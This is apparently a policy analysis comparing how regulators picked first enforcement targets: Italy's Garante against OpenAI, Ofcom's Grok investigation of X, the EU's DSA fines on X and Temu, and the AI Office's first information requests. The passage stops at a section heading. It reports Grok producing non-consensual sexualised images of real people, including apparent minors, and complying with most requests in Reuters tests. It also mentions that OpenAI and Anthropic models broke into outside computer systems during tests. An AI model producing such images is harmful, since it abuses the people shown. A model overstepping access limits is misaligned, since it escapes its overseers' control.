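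The risk of losing a case to another authority matters less when one company causes far more harm than the rest. In the chatbot example, the case against the largest company concerns 45,000 illegal images a month. Even if the regulator had a 90 per cent chance of losing that case to another authority, the expected benefit of pursuing it would be 4,500 images a month, against 1,900 for the company that ignored two letters. However, a failed case takes up the same investigators as a successful one, so it may be better to pursue the largest company by a different method.

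The Court of Rome noted that the GDPR lets any authority concerned take provisional measures when it urgently needs to protect people, even if another authority is in the lead. The Italian regulator may therefore still be able to impose a temporary ban, like the one in March 2023, on a company based in Ireland, for up to three months. It cannot impose an ordinary fine on such a company.

The Garante could also have split its case. OpenAI had failed to report the leak by 23 March 2023 and failed to agree the information campaign by 15 May. Both violations were simple to prove, and together they accounted for €6 million of the fine. The Garante took about nine months from formal proceedings to a decision. At that speed, it would have had to open a separate case on the leak by early May 2023 to finish before Ireland took over. A case on the campaign would have had to go somewhat faster. OpenAI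 could still have appealed on other grounds, and the larger questions about training would have gone to Ireland anyway.

Handing over the whole file in February 2024 would have been the safest course legally. Ireland could have used the Italian evidence, and the Garante could have objected to a weak draft decision. But the authorities that did hand over their files had still seen no published decision two years later.

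## Britain, Grok and the smaller sites

In the last week of December 2025, users of the social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok has its own account on X, so a user could point it to someone's picture, ask for the person in a transparent bikini and get the result as a public post. The requests seem to have begun with adult-content creators who wanted sexualised pictures of themselves for advertising. Other users soon asked for similar pictures of celebrities, strangers and some children.

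Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports an early measurement by the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of the images, 53 per cent showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of those people presented as women. About 2 per cent appeared to be 18 or younger. The researchers also counted more than 350 public figures, about a third of them political. These results come from a sample, so they do not give the total number of images. They also do not show how many were illegal, because "minimal attire" can include a creator's own advertising, and the researchers relied on Google's Gemini model to judge ages.

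Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to protect people in Britain from illegal content and children from pornography. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was complying (Ofcom, 2026). X met the deadline. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and by 15 January, ten days after Ofcom's first contact, X had said that it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people.

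Ofcom cannot take all the credit for X's changes to Grok. Malaysia and the Philippines had blocked Grok, and they lifted the blocks after X announced the changes, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The British case may have worried X more, since it could end in a fine of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, but there is no good way to separate its effect from that of the blocks.

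X could argue that the choice was political. PoliticsHome reports that in November, before the craze began, more than 30 MPs and peers asked Ofcom to investigate X urgently. Musk wrote that Britain wanted "any excuse for censorship". Like the Garante in the ChatGPT case, Ofcom can answer that it was reacting to a public event. It also let X explain itself first.

### Was X like its rivals?

The first company a regulator targets usually complains that other companies do the same thing. Whether X could say so depends on whether "the same thing" refers to capability, safeguards or distribution. Any good image editor can redraw someone's clothes. Its safeguards determine whether it will do so for a user, and the way the product distributes images determines how many people see the result.

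Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok's safeguards in January, after X had announced its restrictions. The Independent reports that they gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, explaining that the person had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had said the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. The rate fell from 82 to 67 per cent, but with so few requests the drop could be due to chance.

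The reporters tried the same or nearly the same requests on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. ChatGPT and Gemini can also edit photographs of people, so Grok probably differed from them in its safeguards rather than its capability. But the test was small and the reporters did not try to get around the safeguards, so a determined user might get further with any of the three. The reporters also did not ask for nudity, so some of the images Grok made may have been legal.

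Grok also published its pictures on a network where the woman's friends and colleagues could see them, whereas ChatGPT and Gemini normally show a picture only to the user who asked for it. The services that most resembled Grok were "nudify" sites, which exist to undress people in photographs, but these are small and a user has to go looking for them.

X therefore does not fit the example of six chatbot companies with the same fault. It would have been one of many violators under a law that banned the capability, but under a law about safeguards or public distribution it stood out among the large companies, so choosing it first was hardly selective enforcement.

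Reuters found this out with only nine people in a few days. Before opening a case, a regulator could run the same test on every large product and publish the results, which would make it harder for the first target to claim that the regulator had singled it out. Ofcom announced its own audit on 17 February, five weeks after opening the case. According to Digital Policy Alert, the audit covered X and Grok on X.

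### Why the case is against X and not xAI

xAI makes Grok, but Ofcom's case is against the company that runs X. The reason is the way the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. In February 2026 Ofcom explained that a chatbot is wholly outside the Act if it does not let users interact with one another, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot produce pornography. Even when the Act does cover a chatbot, it may not cover every image the chatbot makes. For an illegal image made by Grok without searching the internet, the position was roughly this:

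| What happens to the image | Duties under the Act, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grok's account posts it on X | X must assess the risk, take proportionate steps to prevent such images and remove them quickly |
| A user makes it in the separate Grok service and can share it with other users there | The provider of that service has similar duties |
| A user makes it there and nobody else can see it | None, unless the image is pornographic |
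| Nobody else can see it and it is pornographic | The provider must check that its users are adults |

Oddly, the last row means that if a chatbot makes a pornographic image of a real woman for one user, the provider has done what this part of the Act requires as long as that user has proved he is over 18.

Ofcom therefore could not investigate how the separate Grok service created illegal images. In February it was still deciding whether to investigate that service's age checks.

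X's January restrictions blocked sexualised images in Grok's public posts, where the Act applies most clearly. X also announced further restrictions for places where such content is illegal, but did not name those places. Improvement outside Grok's public posts is more doubtful. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June the magazine Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, Grok.com. Guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating openly. The images on Grok.com do not prove that Grok was still making new ones, but xAI had evidently not cleared up its own site five months after the scandal.

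A regulator that wants to begin with the most harmful company should count only the harm that its law allows it to prevent. In the chatbot example, the largest company produces 90,000 illegal images a month and has a 50 per cent chance of doing nothing about them. Suppose 87,000 of these images go only to the users who asked for them, and the law covers only images other people can see. The regulator can then act on only 3,000 images, and the company's expected harm falls from 45,000 to 1,500. If the company that ignored two letters publishes all its images, its expected harm is still 1,900, so it becomes the first target.

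Other British laws fill part of the gap. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, opened an investigation into X and xAI that covers how xAI developed Grok and how the companies used it. Since 6 February it has also been illegal to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, but that law is aimed mainly at users, whom the police have to find one at a time.

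In October the Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI. She alleges that Grok made sexualised images and an abusive video of her, and she wants xAI to delete the images and prevent Grok from making more (Tech Times UK, *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images*, 2026). Ofcom's case against X cannot settle whether xAI must do either.

In January the government confirmed that it planned to ban nudification tools. Burton points out in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* that a ban might not cover a general-purpose system like Grok. In September Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes spreading on their platforms. Those measures deal with distribution, so they would do little about an image that a user generates with a chatbot but doesn't share.

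### The case in October

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, describes a fault that had little to do with Grok. In certain circumstances, users who had not proved their age could still open pornography behind X's age gate. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then stopped examining X's duties to children, without deciding whether X had broken them, and continued the part of the case about illegal content, including intimate images and images of child sexual abuse.

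Ofcom narrowed the case so that it would go faster. That is a sensible use of investigators, and it rewards a company for fixing a fault promptly, as responsive regulation recommends. But other platforms will get no ruling on what X's duties to children required. A company with a similar fault may conclude that it can wait until Ofcom finds the fault before fixing it.

The case page gives no figures for what Grok was still producing. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok, but does not describe them. It also repeats a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people who had not consented. This is probably the January finding, and if so it is poor evidence about October.

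At the start of December 2026, the case page still listed the investigation as open and had no newer update, although Ofcom had promised one before the end of the year. Ofcom had not announced a provisional notice, which must come before a final decision. Almost 11 months after Ofcom opened the case, other companies still did not know whether X had broken the law.

Ofcom made more visible progress with X on illegal hate and terrorist posts, without a fine. In May X agreed to review reports of such posts within set times and to send Ofcom performance figures every quarter for a year. It met the targets in its first report, though Ofcom was still concerned about how X handled the posts. The agreement set numerical targets that both sides could check, whereas the Grok case concerns whether a risk assessment was "suitable and sufficient" and whether X's precautions were proportionate, which lawyers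 can dispute at length.

### Age checks on the smaller sites

Ofcom had already been working on pornography for a year when the Grok scandal began, and it had started that work with small companies. On 16 January 2025 it opened its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025), which covers age checks across the whole adult industry. It looked first at the Act's rules for services that publish pornography themselves.

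Missing age checks are much easier to find than a poor risk assessment, because an investigator can open a site and see whether it asks for proof of age. By January 2026 Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms under the Act, for all kinds of violation, and issued six fines, including its first £1 million fine, against the pornography company AVS Group.

One of the six fines was on an AI nudification site, for lacking robust age checks. Like the Garante's penalty for OpenAI's publicity campaign, the fine punished something easier to prove than the conduct that had alarmed people most. It gave other nudify sites a reason to check that their users were adults, but not to stop making fake nude images of people. Ofcom has used the same part of the law against at least one other AI product. GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety* describes an investigation of age checks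 at Novi, which offers an AI companion chatbot.

On 4 September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for not answering a formal information request, which is about the simplest violation a regulator can prove. The site introduced age checks.

On the day it opened the case against X, Ofcom credited its enforcement with three results. Pornography providers had introduced age checks, services that people had used to share images of child sexual abuse had installed software that recognises known images, and some high-risk sites were no longer available in Britain. Ofcom gave no numbers. The Act's main duties also came into force during 2025, so some companies would probably have added age checks even if Ofcom had fined nobody.

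A site can satisfy the Act by blocking British visitors, because the Act protects only people in the United Kingdom. Withdrawal is therefore a better result for Ofcom than for a regulator that wants to change the product itself. But the owner can easily let British visitors back in whenever Ofcom's attention moves elsewhere.

It is unclear whether children are seeing less harmful material. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the chair, Baroness Keeley, cited a recent Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties to protect them began. Harmful content includes more than pornography, so the age checks may have worked while exposure to other harmful content stayed the same.

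Ofcom opened an investigation of Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, on 23 September 2026, more than 20 months after the programme began. On 6 October it opened another into Meta's compliance with its risk assessment duties.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving the largest site until later. If Pornhub checks ages and hundreds of small sites do not, some of its visitors will go to the small sites, so acting against those first protects any large company that complies. Starting with Pornhub would also have had an advantage, because a case against it in 2025 would have attracted more attention than one against a little-known company. Ofcom may not have planned the order, which could have depended on when evidence about each site came in.

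### Unpaid fines

By October 2026 Ofcom had issued 31 fines against 11 companies, for a total of more than £7 million. Only two of the companies had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2 per cent of the total. The fine and payment figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to the Lords committee.

Some of the fines were recent, and Ofcom is pursuing the companies that missed their deadlines, so the share should rise. But Griffiths does not expect this to be easy. Ofcom's early cases were mostly against small services that posed specific risks to British users, and the vast majority of these services are based overseas. If a company has no assets in Britain, Ofcom has to find the assets or the owners elsewhere, and a foreign court may not recognise a British judgment. Some companies have deliberately registered in places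 that require them to disclose very little.

In the deterrence condition, P is the penalty a company expects to pay, which may be far below the fine a regulator announces. If an overseas site thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that Ofcom will collect a £1 million fine, P is £20,000, even if the site is certain to be fined.

As a stronger sanction, Ofcom can also ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with it. However, Griffiths explains that Ofcom can begin this process only while a site is still breaking its duties, and that an unpaid fine alone is not enough.

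Suppose a foreign site earns £50,000 a month from British visitors because it does not check their ages. It earns £500,000 this way during the ten months Ofcom spends investigating, and Ofcom then fines it £1 million. The site blocks British visitors, so it is no longer breaking the law and Ofcom cannot get a court order against it. If the owners have no assets in Britain, they may keep the £500,000. They lose at most their future business in Britain, and they can try to reopen there later.

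Griffiths suggests several changes to the law that would make this harder. Parliament could let courts block a site for not paying a fine, or make an order in advance against a site that has left Britain but could easily return. It could also lower the evidence needed for an interim order, which is now nearly as much as Ofcom needs for a full one. And it could let Ofcom itself order a company to take urgent action during an investigation, a power similar to the one the Garante used against ChatGPT.

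Even without these changes, the fines on small sites may have done some good. The pornography provider that Ofcom fined in September added age checks, and other sites may worry about losing advertisers or payment companies that do not want to deal with a lawbreaker. Publicity about penalties worked for OSHA, but mainly where workers had unions, and no obvious group has similar power over an anonymous pornography site.

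### One large company or many small ones

X announced a change much faster than the site that Ofcom fined in September, but its change was also easier. Blocking one kind of public post probably cost X very little, while a pornography site that checks ages may lose a large share of its visitors. The cost of complying may therefore explain the difference in speed better than company size or publicity does.

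The two efforts also offer other companies different lessons. The duty to check ages is clear, and after several fines a pornography company can be fairly sure what Ofcom expects. The case against X has attracted far more attention, but the large chatbots that Reuters tested already refused such requests, so they had little to change. A decision against X would matter more to other social networks that are adding image tools, because it would show them what kind of risk assessment Ofcom considers good enough before a launch. They cannot learn this until Ofcom publishes its decision.

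Enforcing against large companies takes more resources. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, described a court hearing that week at which Ofcom had two lawyers against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. He said Ofcom has about 450 people for online safety, so it can run a case against X and dozens of small ones at the same time. A regulator with eight investigators would have had to choose between pursuing X and continuing its work on pornography.

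Cheshire also told MPs that X "has changed", and that before the investigation Ofcom did not know what Grok had done. So an investigation can help a regulator long before it ends. But Cheshire has an interest in presenting Ofcom's work as a success, and most of X's publicly known changes to Grok came in the first three days of the case, before Ofcom had used its formal powers to demand information.

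A large company has more to lose than a small site. According to Clubic, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million when it prepared to sell shares to the public. That figure covers far more than the British case, but small pornography sites don't have to give investors such warnings. Griffiths expects large companies to be more likely to pay their fines, since they usually have assets in Britain that bailiffs can seize. Ofcom's cases against X, Aylo and Meta have not yet gone far enough to show whether this is true.

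## The European Union and X

The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for breaches unrelated to AI, about three weeks before X's users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. This was the first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and risks to the public. The Commission had cases open against several other large companies at the time, and it has since had to defend its decision to finish the X case first against criticism from X, its owner Elon Musk and the American government.

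The Act's heaviest duties apply to platforms that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. The Commission enforces these duties itself. After opening formal proceedings, it can issue preliminary findings. It can then either fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover or accept binding commitments, which work like a settlement.

### Three breaches that outsiders could check

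The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) covers three breaches. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, describes the evidence for each:

- Blue ticks. Twitter, as X used to call itself, gave a blue tick to accounts whose owners it had identified. X sells the tick to subscribers but kept its appearance and the word "verified". Its reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each account.
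- The advertising archive. The Act requires large platforms to keep a searchable public record of the advertisements they show. X's search tool checked for results 100 times, at two-second intervals, so every report took 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even an empty one. French researchers found only 58 per cent of the advertisements in their sample in the archive.
- Researchers' access to data. The duty to give researchers access to public data applied to X from 28 August 2023. X approved no application before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8 per cent of them.

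The Commission called the breaches "self-explanatory". Fabbri notes that outside researchers could in principle have reached most of the same results without confidential documents, and suggests that proving something like the addictiveness of TikTok's feed may take other methods.

### Why X came first

Peers (2025), in *The Digital Service’s Act Main Character*, sets out how far the Commission had got with other companies when it fined X:

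| Company | Position on 5 December 2025 |
|---|---|
| X | Fine on three issues; investigation of illegal content and disinformation still open |
| Meta | Preliminary findings on researchers' access and on how users report illegal content and appeal; other issues open |
| TikTok | Binding commitments on its advertising archive and on a rewards programme; preliminary finding on researchers' access; other issues open |
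| AliExpress | Binding commitments on several issues; preliminary finding on its assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| Temu | Preliminary finding on illegal products; other issues open |
| Pornography sites | Proceedings open on the protection of children |

The Commission evidently did not enforce in order of severity. A misleading tick can help a fraudster, but few people would consider it more serious than the sale of dangerous products or children's access to pornography. Even within X's case, the Commission decided the less harmful issues first. Its decision settled three of the four numbered cases it had opened against X in December 2023, but not the one on illegal content and disinformation.

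Readiness explains more of why the Commission fined X first. The case against X began four months before the one against Meta and ten months before the one against Temu, and the evidence was simple. The law had also become safer to rely on, because shortly before the fine the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to the special rules for large platforms, including those on advertising archives and researchers' access. Peers thinks the Commission probably took that judgment into account. An agency about to issue its first fine has good reason to wait for such a ruling.

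The Commission issued its preliminary findings on X in July 2024 and took another 17 months to reach a decision. With Temu, the same step took about ten months. Peers calls the delay on X "obvious stalling". Peers also observes that the Commission was moving ahead on issues other than social media content, where the law is harder and the political risk is greater because the owners of X and Meta are close to the American government. If politics affected the timing, it may have delayed the fine on X instead of hastening it.

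TikTok's treatment is harder to explain by readiness. It also had a problem with its advertising archive, but the Commission accepted its commitments on nearly the same day as it fined X. As Peers points out, companies from any country can negotiate commitments. Responsive regulation recommends fining a company that holds out and settling with one that agrees to change. In this case, that also meant very different results for two companies with similar faults.

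### The case for political selection

X's supporters argue that the Commission picked the company for its politics and then found something to fine it for. ADF International, an advocacy group helping X in court, makes this case most fully in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). The group is not a neutral source, but some of its evidence is awkward for the Commission.

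In 2023, before the Act's main duties applied, Twitter withdrew from the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, replied publicly, "You can run but you can't hide," and said his teams would be ready to enforce the law. According to ADF International, Breton also pressed Musk to censor a live interview with Donald Trump in 2024. Breton was in office when the Commission opened its case against X and issued its preliminary findings. The Commission writes guidance under the Act, investigates companies and decides whether to fine them, so no independent body reviewed the choice of X before the fine.

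A common reply to the charge of censorship is that the fine concerned blue ticks, advertisements and data access, not anyone's opinions. This is a fairly good answer. Even Amazon, which had every reason to attack the rules on advertising archives and researchers' access, did not argue that they restricted free expression. But the fine could still have been a pretext, since an official who disliked what people said on X could have the company fined for a bad search tool. Testing for that requires comparing X with companies that had the same faults.

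Breton's remarks are the best evidence of hostility, but they do not prove that hostility decided the outcome. He had left the Commission by the time of the fine, and his successors had a strong reason to avoid a fight with Washington.

### What X argues in court

X and its owner went to the General Court in February 2026. X's public statement complains of a superficial investigation and procedural breaches "suggesting prosecutorial bias". The legal arguments are drier. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the eight grounds that X's parent company, X.AI Holdings, relies on in its own action:

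- Three dispute that the parent company is a "provider" of X and can be liable for it.
- One alleges violations of its rights of defence, including the use of evidence it had not seen and a refusal of full access to the file.
- Three argue that the Commission read the rules on ticks, advertising archives and researchers' access too broadly.
- One attacks the fine, partly because the Commission did not allow for the novelty of the alleged infringement.

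None of the eight alleges that the Commission treated X worse than another platform. X's operating company and Musk have brought separate actions. Brandstätter and Hirst (2026), in *X challenges EU's evidence handling in Digital Services Act court appeal*, report that X also objects to the conditions under which it could examine the evidence.

Any first target can make the argument about novelty. The first company fined under a new law has no earlier decision to learn from, while its rivals can read the decision against it and adjust. X complained during the investigation that the Commission gave too little guidance. The argument is much stronger when the duty is vague than when the violation is a search tool that makes people wait three minutes for an empty file.

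### Washington joins the case

On 24 September 2026 the American government applied to intervene in support of X and Musk. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the case is the first challenge to an enforcement action under the Act to reach the General Court. The department argues that the Commission acted against American companies that do not operate in the EU, ignored the usual separation between a company and its shareholders, and made Musk personally liable.

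These objections arise from the Commission's choice of whom to name. It addressed the decision to X's European company, two parent companies and Musk, treating them as a single economic unit, as it does in competition cases. That probably makes the fine easier to collect, and it allowed the Commission to consider the whole unit's turnover. Ofcom's trouble collecting fines from small foreign sites shows why a regulator might want this. However, it also gave a foreign government a reason to join the case, which a decision against the European company alone would mostly have avoided. A regulator with a new law may not want to test the law's content and its reach in the same case.

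Officials also faced personal consequences. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers*, report that Musk threatened a response against the individuals responsible. Two weeks after the fine, the US government announced visa restrictions on Breton and four disinformation researchers.

### The Commission's answer

The day after the American application, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters, "We are enforcing our legislation objectively, transparently and with a solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). He also said that the judges are fully independent, according to AFP's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026).

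"Transparently" is the weakest of these claims. The public first read the decision at the end of January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published a copy they had obtained by subpoena. The research group EU DisinfoLab had asked the Commission for it three weeks earlier. Regnier explained that the Commission publishes its decisions only after checking them for confidential information. That concern is legitimate, but the delay let fierce critics of the Commission publish the decision first.

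The Commission can better answer the charge that it is biased against American companies. By Peers's count, it had taken more enforcement actions against non-American companies than against American ones, although slightly more than half of the companies under the strictest rules were American. (Peers is openly hostile to Musk, but his count can be checked against the public list of cases.) At the time of his count, the Commission had accepted commitments only from Chinese companies, which could mean either that it was more lenient with them or that they were more willing to settle.

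In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, a Chinese-owned shopping site, €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products. Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA* confirms that this was only the second fine under the Act and the largest up to then. The Commission had opened the case in October 2024, according to The Paypers' *The European Commission fines Temu EUR 200 mln*, so it did not invent the case to answer its critics. In November it issued a preliminary finding against TikTok over what the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* calls the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommendations.

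These cases show that the Commission also pursues companies from outside America. Meta is a better comparison for judging whether it chose X over other American companies because of Musk's views. The Commission had reached a preliminary finding against Meta on researchers' access before it fined X, so it was not ignoring the same fault elsewhere. On 3 December 2026 it added a preliminary finding on scam advertisements, in proceedings that began in April 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta's case has moved more slowly, at least on that issue, but scam advertising is harder to prove than a broken archive, so the slower pace is not good evidence of favouritism.

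### What X agreed to change

X began to comply while it was still fighting the fine. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) announced on 16 July that X would make its advertising archive faster and easier to search, process researchers' applications faster, give researchers data for free and stop using its terms of service to prevent eligible researchers from collecting public posts automatically. X has six months to make these changes and must then submit an outside audit. The plan covers two of the three breaches but not the third, which concerns the blue ticks.

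The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had advised in June that the plan as a whole was insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit. The Commission accepted it anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Commission was determined to punish X. Nobody can yet tell whether the first fine under the Act has fixed the faults it punished, because the deadline is in January 2027.

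### The Grok investigation

In January 2026 the Commission opened a separate investigation into Grok's sexualised images on X, which was still open at the start of December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle argues that the investigation's outcome will affect much more than Grok. Some of the images showed the sexual abuse of children, which is the most clearly illegal kind of content. She asks what anyone can expect from the Commission on disinformation or addictive design if it cannot secure real consequences in this case.

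Other companies could well reason this way. But even if an image is illegal, the Commission still has to show that X broke the Act by assessing its risks badly or taking inadequate precautions, and X can contest both.

Large platforms must assess the risks from their service "and its related systems" every year. X has produced three such reports, and Vergnolle finds that none of them mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X submitted its first report in September 2023, before xAI had released Grok, so only the later two could have covered it. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok in those two because it is either part of X or a related system.

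Anyone can see that Grok is missing from the reports, which makes this part of the case much easier to prove than a claim that X's filters were too weak. The fine on Temu also strengthens the case, since the European Commission (2026) called a failure to assess risks properly "a particularly serious infringement". The Commission could decide this issue first and leave the filters for later, as it did with the ticks and the advertising archive. Temu's case took 19 months from opening to fine. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come in about August 2027, more than a year and a half after the scandal.

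The EU's new ban on AI nudification tools took effect the same week Vergnolle's article appeared. She doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing existing ones. The EU can do both, but a company that has seen no decision on Grok under the earlier law has little reason to expect a quick decision under the ban.

### How the Commission could have defended its choice

The easiest improvement would have been to publish, with the fine, a page or two on why X's case was ready first. The Commission could have said that it had opened this case before those against Meta and Temu, that outsiders could check the evidence, that the General Court had just upheld two of the three rules, and that TikTok had agreed to repair its archive. It could also have released an edited version of the decision the same day, having had 17 months to prepare one. But to be honest about the timing, the Commission would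 also have had to explain those 17 months, which would have reflected badly on it if the reason was fear of American retaliation.

Parallel cases would have been more persuasive, because they directly test whether enforcement is a pretext. The Commission had preliminary findings on researchers' access against X, Meta and TikTok, which have different owners and politics. If it had decided all three cases together, X could hardly have claimed that it was being singled out. But waiting to do so would have delayed researchers' access to X's data. The scam case against Meta took more than two and a half years to reach even preliminary findings. As a quicker alternative, the Commission could have published a comparison of how well all the large platforms met each duty, including the faults it had settled without a fine.

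Published criteria would have helped only if they had existed before the Commission opened the case in December 2023. They might also have led to a different choice, since a Commission that put harm first would not have started with blue ticks. Criteria that gave weight to clear evidence and refusal to settle could have justified the choice, but they might also encourage a regulator to pursue minor faults because those are easy to prove. Criteria lose much of their value if the commissioner in charge publicly threatens one company before the law applies to it.

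The comparison between platforms would probably have done the most to answer the charge that X was chosen for political reasons, and the explanation of timing would have required the least work. Neither would have stopped the American government from going to court, because its objections concern who is liable for X and how far European law reaches.

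## Questioning many developers before choosing one

The European Commission also enforces the EU's AI Act. It sent questions to more than 30 companies under the Act before it opened a case against any of them. By October it had narrowed its attention to OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers that had each announced that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. A regulator that questions many companies can compare them before it picks a first target. But if it then pursues the ones that were open about their faults, other developers may keep quiet about theirs.

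### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Every company that provides such a model in the EU must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks or a loss of human control, must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

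These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out four powers that it gained on that date:

- It can request documents and information, and fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and demand the access they need.
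- It can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the second power can include access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and everything the company's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did.

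The same regulation lets the Commission use its investigative and corrective powers before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases it can also keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a violation. So the AI Office can do a lot without choosing a first target.

The Commission can also wait longer than the Italian authority could with ChatGPT. The AI Act puts the Commission in charge of these models, so a developer cannot move its case to another country by opening an office there. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years start when it stops.

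The AI Office is limited more by its staffing than by its legal powers. According to Pisonero Hernández, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety before enforcement began. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

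### Who received the first questions

The AI Office's first requests for information are dated 24 August 2026. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them. Each request carried the title "Simple request for information", and companies whose models pose systemic risks got extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026) describes the letters as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

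Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, described two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) gives the most detail on the safety strand. The office asked how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Nemko Digital also reports that only selected developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions, while the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies. AFP applies the figure of 30 to both strands together. Mätzler's account of extra questions fits Nemko Digital's version slightly better than AFP's.

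Cornelißen cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, similarly said that some developers were left out because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them in recent months.

On this account, a developer could avoid a formal request by already talking to the regulator. This is consistent with responsive regulation, and it spares the office from requesting information it already has. But a company can meet with a regulator often without telling it much. An official said in March that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the compulsory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Large developers can also afford to keep staff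 in Brussels for such meetings, while a start-up in Asia usually can't.

What counted as contact also varied. In May the Commission praised OpenAI for "proactively offering" access to a new cybersecurity model, according to ShareCompare (2026). It had held only four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, a comparable model, and those talks were at an earlier stage. Both companies were presumably in contact with the Commission by any definition, but OpenAI had offered much more.

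Informal answers are also weaker evidence than replies to formal requests. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading reply to a formal request, and it can compare different companies' replies to the same questions. If dialogue did exempt the largest developers in August, the office got comparable answers from everyone except the companies whose models worried it most. It could have sent all the developers the same questions and let those already in dialogue point to documents they had supplied.

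### The narrowing to OpenAI and Anthropic

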